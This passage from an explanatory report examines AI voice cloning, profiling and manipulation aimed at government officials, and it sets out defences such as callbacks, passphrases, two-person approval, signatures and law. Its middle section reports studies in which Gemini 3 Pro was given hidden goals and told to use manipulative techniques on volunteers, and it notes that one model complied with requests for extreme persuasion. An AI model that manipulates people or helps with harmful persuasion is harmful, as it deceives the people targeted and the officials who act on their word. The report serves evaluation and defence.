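But assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate the chance that repeated attempts on the same person will succeed. A 1 percent success rate might mean that one person in 100 always falls for the trick and the other 99 never do. Approaching 1,000 people would still produce about ten successes, but approaching one randomly chosen official 100 times would have only a 1 percent chance of working, compared with 63 percent if the attempts were independent.

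A successful deception would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe. Suppose the five approaches have a 5 percent chance of deceiving the official, and the deception matters only if a crisis is under way and nobody discovers the truth in time. If each of those conditions has a 10 percent chance of being met, the overall chance is 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. Although a success rate that low would be of little use to a criminal, it would be a very high risk if the possible result were nuclear war.

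### What AI developers test

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" in its definition of harmful manipulation, as quoted in European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025). AI developers focus much less on decision-makers in their own frameworks.

OpenAI's framework is meant to meet the European code's requirements, among others. Its definition of harmful manipulation would cover deceiving a single minister, but all its examples concern influence operations, elections, public opinion or democratic processes. The company has detailed risk levels for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but none yet for manipulation. It says monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

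This continues a change from April 2025, when OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of its main policy on severe risks. OpenAI said it would instead rely on rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. One critic told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable, because manipulation is hard to test before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon.

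Monitoring is well suited to detecting campaigns that use many accounts or produce a lot of similar text. It is less likely to catch a single tailored letter to a minister, which may look like ordinary correspondence.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

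Google recommends the same level of protection against theft for models that reach its harmful manipulation threshold as for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks. It argues against stricter security because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. That argument is reasonable for propaganda but not for a false warning during a missile crisis, because the warning could do its harm in minutes and involve only one target.

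Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on 610 British volunteers from an online research platform. Some talked with the model, which was told to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques. Others read cards with arguments. The model changed beliefs and behavior more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the level that would trigger a closer review.

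*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* explains the method and extends it to 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. They then either talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read cards, and gave a second rating. To measure behavior, the researchers asked participants, for example, to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus for a cause. The model always had a hidden goal, and in some conversations the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques.

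Those instructions raised the share of replies containing a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, from 8.8 to 30.3 percent. But they didn't significantly increase the effect of the policy conversations on people's beliefs or behavior. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing. Counting manipulative remarks is therefore a poor way to measure how dangerous a model is.

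The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. If results don't carry over from one country's volunteers to another's, there is little reason to assume they carry over to ministers. The experiments used only text, and the researchers left highly personalized manipulation for future work.

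Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no threshold for persuasion. Two of its four thresholds cover help with making chemical or biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. The policy does treat a model's own tendency to deceive or manipulate users as part of the risk from misaligned AI. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the company's August 2026 risk report, which covers the same three areas but has no separate analysis of people using Claude to manipulate others. Anthropic says it handles other concerns through its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society.

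*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study by outside researchers, tested whether models will attempt harmful persuasion. Recent GPT and Claude models refused nearly all requests to argue for things such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them. But someone who wants to influence Keller would probably ask for a polite letter about electricity prices, which no model has an obvious reason to refuse.

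None of these tests involved a named official or recruited people of high rank. A developer could run a closer test by inviting retired ministers and officers to a crisis exercise, then giving the same model a profile of some participants and no information about the others. Forty volunteers would be far too few to detect the small effects seen in opinion experiments, but probably enough to show whether a profile raised the model's success rate from 10 to 60 percent. That is the kind of increase that would matter most when an attacker has only a few chances.

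## What protects officials and the people who act on their word?

Anyone who wants to misuse Anna Keller's authority or steer her decisions has to complete several steps. They may collect data about her and build a profile. They must then contact someone, make that person believe them and get that person to act. Different measures interrupt different steps:

| Step | Measures that can interrupt it | Main gap |
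|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Limits on data sales, removal of home addresses, secure messaging accounts | Speeches, votes and interviews stay public |
| Building a profile | AI companies' rules on profiling | Anyone can run free models privately |
| Making contact | Protected contact lists, blocked accounts and phone lines | An official's office has to be reachable |
| Being believed | Callbacks, agreed phrases, digital signatures | People skip checks when they are in a hurry |
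| Causing an action | Approval by two people, delay | Neither can take back a secret told on the phone |

The most dependable measures interrupt the last two steps. Keller can't withdraw ten years of speeches or stop a fraudster from copying her voice from television, but her ministry decides how it makes payments and who may release a document.

### Rules that work even when the voice is perfect

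Separate-channel verification means confirming a request through a contact route that the requester did not supply. The FBI advises anyone contacted by a supposed senior official to find that person's phone number independently and call it before responding. If a clone of Keller calls the finance clerk, the clerk can hang up and dial Keller's real office, without having to judge whether the voice was genuine.

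Some foreign ministers already check this way. Marco Rubio said that within days after he became secretary of state, ministers were calling the State Department to ask whether he had just texted them, Lyngaas reports in *Why fake AI calls impersonating US officials are ‘the new normal’*.

Caller ID is poor evidence of who is calling. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, an experiment with simulated scam calls, found that faking the displayed number was extremely effective. Names in messaging apps are even easier to fake, because users choose their own. An impostor posing as Marco Rubio used the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov", which looks like an official email address (CBS News, *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, 2025).

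A phone number or website that someone finds in a hurry can also be false. *The FBI warns that scammers are impersonating its agents to rob victims* (Komando, 2026) describes criminals who used AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials and copies of the bureau's site for reporting online crime. The clerk should therefore call a number that the ministry stored before the request arrived.

Hanging up itself helps because it gives people time to think. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson point out that people in a live conversation feel pressure to respond quickly and don't get the time that an email would allow.

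When a callback is impractical, for example because Keller is abroad and has borrowed a phone, her staff can check her identity with a phrase agreed in advance. The FBI recommends one for families. Experts from "Call Back Yourself", a Moscow city government project, advise choosing a word that attackers could not guess even after studying someone's social media, according to Moskva News Agency. The phrase should therefore not appear in any profile of Keller. She should agree on it in person, because messages can be stolen, and replace it after using it on an open line. Her staff must also refuse any caller who claims to have forgotten it.

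Approval by two people helps only if the second person checks the request independently. If the clerk tells the budget officer that the minister has just called, and the budget officer signs for that reason, one deception has produced both signatures. The ministry must also choose the second person itself. In the New York fraud, the false chief executive referred employees to a lawyer who belonged to the same group.

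Delay gives people time to notice a mistake. Since October 2025, Singapore's major banks have held or rejected digital transfers for 24 hours once a customer has moved more than half of an account's balance within a day, according to Stomp's *Singapore banks to set new scam safeguards on all digital transactions*. In CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*, business professor Kelvin Law says the hold gives the customer, the bank and the police time to find out whether anything is wrong.

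The rule applies to accounts with at least S$50,000, according to Fintech News Singapore. It can inconvenience customers, one of whom complained about a hold on transfers to their own account elsewhere. It also doesn't prevent every large loss, since someone with S$12 million in an account could send S$4.9 million, the sum lost in the false government meeting, without triggering the hold.

Singapore's government has gone further by ruling out some requests. The Singapore Police Force says officials will never use email, phone or video calls to ask for a money transfer or bank login details, tell people to install apps from unofficial stores, or pass a call to the police or another official. The last rule targets a common trick in which a fake company representative passes the victim to a fake official. AsiaOne's *'A call from me?* (2026) reports that Lee Hsien Loong, a former prime minister,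 acted out a scam call from himself in a video to publicize the rule about money.

A citizen who knows these rules can recognize the fraud from the request alone, without having to decide whether the prime minister's face is real. A ministry can't use the same rules with its own staff, because the real Keller does sometimes need the finance clerk to make a payment.

### An urgent call from the minister

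Suppose the finance clerk's phone rings at 4:40 p.m. It shows Keller's number, and the voice is a perfect copy of hers. The caller says that a substation has failed and that a supplier will release emergency generators only if the ministry pays €2 million by five o'clock. She tells the clerk to keep this secret because news of the failure could cause panic. The caller also mentions something Keller said in a meeting that morning.

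The ministry's rule is that nobody pays a new supplier on the basis of an incoming call alone. The clerk tells the caller this, hangs up and calls Keller's private office on the number in the internal directory. Her secretary asks Keller, who is in the next room. Keller has called nobody, so the fraud fails. This check doesn't depend on how good the voice is or what the caller knows about the meeting.

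A better-equipped attacker could defeat the callback, so the ministry needs the other rules too:

| What the attacker has | What still stops the payment |
|---|---|
| A perfect voice and a faked number | A callback to the private office |
| Control of Keller's phone and messages | A callback to the office landline instead of her mobile |
| Keller herself, deceived by a false supplier | A budget officer who checks the supplier |
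| A dishonest clerk | A budget officer who has to approve the payment |

A callback can't help when Keller has been deceived, because she will sincerely confirm the request. The same is true of a president who believes a false warning.

The rule also has to apply to the real Keller. If she shouts at a clerk even once for calling back, the staff will learn to make an exception for angry ministers, and any impostor can imitate anger. She could instead thank the next person who checks on her. Calling back would delay a genuine emergency payment by perhaps ten minutes, so the ministry should arrange a faster route in advance, with named deputies who can approve a payment at night.

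These rules work better for payments than for conversations. If someone impersonating Rubio asks a foreign minister what his government will accept in a trade negotiation, the damage is done once the minister answers. A second approver or a 24-hour hold can't undo it, so the minister has to verify the caller before talking. Officials could arrange all sensitive calls through their offices, but they would lose some of the speed and informality that make a private call useful.

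Governments may also need a plan for what to do after a fake call. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP asked whether the State Department had done any planning to reduce the risk of deepfakes triggering diplomatic incidents.

### Does training or checking reduce losses?

Most evidence on training concerns phishing emails, and the best of it is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system received ten different test emails over eight months. Employees who clicked saw training material, except those in a control group, who saw an error page. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 percent. Failure rates did not differ significantly by how recently employees had completed the annual security course.

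One reason is that few people used the material. More than half of training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The email itself mattered far more, since some emails got clicks from 1 or 2 percent of recipients and others from over 30 percent. Even if training cut a ministry's click rate from 10 to 8 percent, 80 people in a staff of 1,000 would still click, and an attacker may need only one of them.

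*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more favorable results for continuous training. The success rate of simulated attacks fell from 8.5 percent in January to 2.8 percent in August, then averaged 4.2 percent in the last quarter. The paper acknowledges that factors other than training may have affected these results. For example, if the August emails were easier to recognize as attacks than the January ones, the improvement would look larger than it was.

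Training can also backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People clicked on a test email 20 percent of the time if they had clicked on the previous one, and 9 percent of the time if they had not. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a mistake without consequences can embolden people. Training pages that appealed to emotion or clearly asked people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect.

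The experiment that most closely resembles a fraudulent phone call was small. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) describes how students phoned 48 researchers at a Dutch university and tried to persuade them to install software that would supposedly stop their computers from sending spam. Of those who had seen no warning, 46 percent complied. Among those who had received a leaflet and a card telling them to verify all requests, one of 11 complied when called a week later, and six of 11 when called after two weeks.

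The evidence that the warning's effect faded comes from five people. The researchers also counted anyone who didn't remember the warning as unwarned, which may have made it look more effective than it was. Still, a short-lived effect would fit an earlier experiment that Ho and colleagues describe, in which emails warning of consequences worked as well as training. Both results suggest that staff benefit more from frequent reminders than from lessons in spotting fakes.

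There seems to be no published trial comparing offices that adopted a callback rule with offices that didn't. The argument for callbacks rests on incidents in which a check exposed the fraud, and on the reasoning behind the rule. Biometric Update's *FBI warns of AI-generated voice scams impersonating government officials* (2025) adds an example from the password company LastPass. An employee received calls, texts and a voicemail in the chief executive's cloned voice, ignored them because they came outside normal business channels, and reported them. The employee could do this by knowing which channels the company normally used, without training in recognizing synthetic voices.

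Outsiders can interrupt frauds in progress, as they have in Singapore. In the first half of 2026, police and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in potential losses by contacting people at various stages of being scammed, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). People still lost S$410.6 million in that period. If all the prevented losses would otherwise have happened, the interventions cut total losses by about 24 percent (127.1/(127.1 + 410.6)), but some of these people would have stopped on their own. An operation with five banks averted more than S$38 million in losses in two months, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026).

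The trends differ sharply between kinds of fraud:

| Losses in Singapore | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All scams | S$500.2 million | S$410.6 million |
| Impersonation of government officials | S$132.9 million | S$90.8 million |
| Business email compromise | S$19.5 million | S$57.3 million |

Singapore introduced many measures at once, so we can't tell from these figures which ones worked. But the contrast is consistent with flat prohibitions protecting the public better than they protect employees. A citizen can learn that officials never ask for transfers, but an accountant gets genuine requests from executives and suppliers every week and has to check them.

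### Protecting accounts and contact lists

A stolen account helps an attacker with nearly every step, as the FaceStealer thefts showed. The FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, report in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) that hackers had taken over thousands of accounts worldwide. Current and former American officials were among the targets. The Dutch intelligence services gave a similar warning about government employees in their country, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing* (2026).

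The hackers posed as the apps' support services and persuaded users to hand over a code or connect another device. They did not break the apps' encryption. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) reports that by June they were also asking for backup recovery keys, which unlock a user's old messages. A user who has shared a key can generate a new one, but this doesn't protect a backup that the hackers have already downloaded.

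The agencies advise users never to share a PIN or login code for something they did not start. They also advise users to check group chats for duplicate or false accounts, and to confirm any doubtful member outside the app. Automatic deletion of old messages limits what a thief can read, and so what a behavioral model could learn about Keller's private reasoning. But officials must often keep records by law, so the agencies tell users to check the retention rules for work devices first.

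An official's contacts need protection too. In the first half of 2026, Singapore had 391 reported cases of criminals using hijacked WhatsApp accounts to ask the owners' contacts for money. Victims typically discovered the fraud only when they checked with the account's owner, which they could have done before paying.

After the Rubio impersonation, a State Department cable told diplomats they "may wish to warn external partners" (Hansler, *Someone using AI to impersonate Marco Rubio contacted at least five people*). The cable told staff to report attempts to the department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security and outsiders to report them to the FBI (Biometric Update, *AI voice deepfake of US Secretary of State triggers global security alert*). If one minister reports a false message quickly, the department can warn the others before they reply.

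### Proving identity with keys

People can use cryptography to check a device without having to judge a voice. The device holds a private key, which is a very large secret number, and other people hold a matching public key. The other side sends the device a random number, and the device uses its private key to compute a reply. The other side then uses the public key to confirm that only the holder of the private key could have produced that reply. An eavesdropper can't reuse the reply, because the next test uses a different random number.

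Passkeys apply this method to logging in. Singapore added them to Singpass, its national digital identity, in July 2026. A passkey works only with the genuine site, so a false login page can't collect anything useful from it. That makes it safer than a code, which Keller could read aloud to an impostor.

But a key identifies a device or an account, so someone who has taken over Keller's unlocked phone can use her keys. A key also doesn't show that a request is honest. In 80.8 percent of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026, the victims made the transfers themselves. A bank can identify such a customer correctly and still send the money to a criminal.

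When Singapore's major banks phone a customer, their apps show a notice confirming the call, so a call without one is suspicious. A ministry could do the same for calls from Keller's office. Singapore's police also plan to test a single number prefix for their calls to the public. People could recognize it easily, but it would need protection against faked numbers.

Signed records can show where a photograph or video came from. The best-known standard, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it, together with details such as the date and any edits. If someone later changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. If a government signed all its official videos, broadcasters could quickly check whether a video of its president announcing surrender was official.

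A missing signature proves little, however, because most genuine videos don't have one, and many platforms remove signatures from uploaded files. A valid signature shows who signed a file and that it hasn't changed since, but not whether the scene was real. For example, a camera can sign a recording of a screen playing a deepfake.

Signed media also help little with a live call to a personal phone. The clerk hears Keller's words as she speaks them, so there is no finished file to check. The ordinary telephone network also delivers sound without a signed record of how it was made. American phone companies sign many calls, but those signatures concern the right to use a number and don't identify the speaker.

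An app such as Signal can do more. Two people can meet and compare a number derived from their keys, and the app will warn them if a key later changes. But Keller would have to compare numbers in advance with everyone who might act on her word. When she buys a new phone, her contacts get the same warning that an impostor's device would cause, and many of them will probably ignore it.

### What the law covers in late 2026

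Impersonating an official was a crime long before voice cloning existed. American federal law provides up to three years in prison for anyone who pretends to be a federal officer and acts as one or uses the pretense to obtain money, documents or anything else of value. Fraud law covers people who pose as executives. WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026) reports that Texas laws and a new Justice Department task force also address voice-cloning fraud. The main weakness of these protections is that they are hard to enforce when an impostor is abroad or cannot be identified.

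Rights over voice and likeness protect the person copied. A 2024 Tennessee law extends these rights to simulated voices and can make a tool's supplier liable if the tool's main purpose is unauthorized copying. Members of Congress reintroduced a bill for a national right, the NO FAKES Act, in April 2025, and Denmark's government proposed similar protection the same year. These rights could help Keller get a false recording taken down. They do much less for the clerk, who has already sent the money and can't sue an impostor nobody can find. Legislators also have to leave room for satire and criticism of politicians.

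Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required people and organizations that use AI professionally to disclose that their deepfakes are artificial. Companies that supply the generators must also mark their output in a form that software can detect, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give existing systems more time. Labels help honest broadcasters and advertisers, but criminals committing fraud are unlikely to add them. The Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. That ban could cover tailored influence on a minister, but enforcing it would require proof of what the system did.

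Singapore puts duties on the services that impostors use. It has issued directives to Apple, Google and Meta on impersonation scams. In August 2026 it issued stricter codes for messaging and conferencing services, social media and online shops. The government has proposed fines of up to S$10 million for companies that don't comply.

Two American measures restrict the sale of personal data to foreign adversaries. A 2024 law forbids data brokers to supply sensitive data about Americans, including private messages, precise locations, calendars and address books, to countries such as China and Russia or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 is stricter about officials' data. It generally forbids selling these countries sensitive data marketed as linked to current or recent government employees, however few people the data covers. But a foreign intelligence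 service can still try to buy the data through a front company, steal it or collect public posts.

Other laws let officials have their home addresses taken offline. In 2020 a lawyer who had found a federal judge's home address went there and killed her son, Daniel Anderl. New Jersey then gave this right to judges, prosecutors and police officers, and a 2022 federal law gives federal judges and their families similar protection. Data brokers have challenged the New Jersey law on free-speech grounds. Protection for legislators and ministers is less consistent and depends on where they serve.

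Removing an official's home address protects her family and denies impostors a detail they could use to sound familiar. It hardly affects predictions of how Keller will vote, because those rely on her votes and speeches, which must remain public so that citizens can hold her to account. European data protection law lets people ask for their personal data to be deleted, but makes exceptions for freedom of expression. It also relaxes its special protection of political opinions when the person who holds them has clearly made them public, as politicians routinely do.

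Officials can slightly reduce their exposure. The FBI advises users of foreign-developed apps to turn off unnecessary data sharing, and Keller's family could make their accounts private. Such steps help most with information that nobody has copied yet. Deleting an old post doesn't remove it from an archive or from a profile that someone has already built.

### What AI companies can refuse

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using a person's likeness or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They also restrict profiling people and inferring sensitive attributes about them. Anthropic prohibits impersonating real people to mislead others about where content came from.

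Such rules are hard to apply because companies can rarely tell from a request why someone wants a file on Keller, and refusing every request about a politician would also block journalists and voters. Companies can respond more easily to an account that requests files on hundreds of legislators.

Some voice-cloning services check consent by asking the speaker to read a given sentence aloud, then comparing the reading with the recordings to be cloned. A fraudster who has only Keller's television interviews would have trouble supplying that sentence. However, four of the six voice-cloning products that Consumer Reports examined in 2025 had no meaningful technical check and relied on the user's word. Services can also block the voices of well-known politicians, but they are unlikely to block those of a junior minister or a ministry's finance director.

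A voice-cloning service's consent check doesn't stop an impostor who uses other software. Lyngaas notes that anyone can clone a voice with any of a dozen free programs, and a supplier can't withdraw a program that people have already downloaded. Company rules can stop careless users, make impersonation harder and produce evidence for investigators, but a capable state can avoid them.

### Should officials test models of themselves?

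Keller could ask her security staff to find out what an AI agent can learn about her. With an agent like that of Chen and colleagues, a ministry could afford to repeat the search every few months. The search might find her daughter's school, a private phone number in an old document or a false claim that an impostor might repeat. Her staff could try to remove some of these and stop using the others as proof of identity.

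A digital twin that predicts Keller's votes would be less useful. If it did no better than assuming she votes with her party, she might conclude that nobody can model her, but a foreign service with her stolen messages could have a much better twin. If it did well, she could do little about it, because she can't change her public record and voting unpredictably to confuse the twin would be a bad way to govern.

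The test also creates a security risk, because anyone who stole a twin built from Keller's private messages would have both the data and a convenient way to query it. Her staff should use only public material, run the model on computers the ministry controls, and delete the profile after the test.

The ministry would probably learn more by testing its office. With Keller's consent, a colleague could use a clone of her voice to phone finance clerks and ask for an urgent payment. The ministry would count how many clerks called back to verify the request, then repeat the test after changing the rule or the reminders. Several ministries could also introduce a callback rule at randomly chosen times and compare the results. This would supply the missing trial, and nobody would have to predict what Keller thinks.
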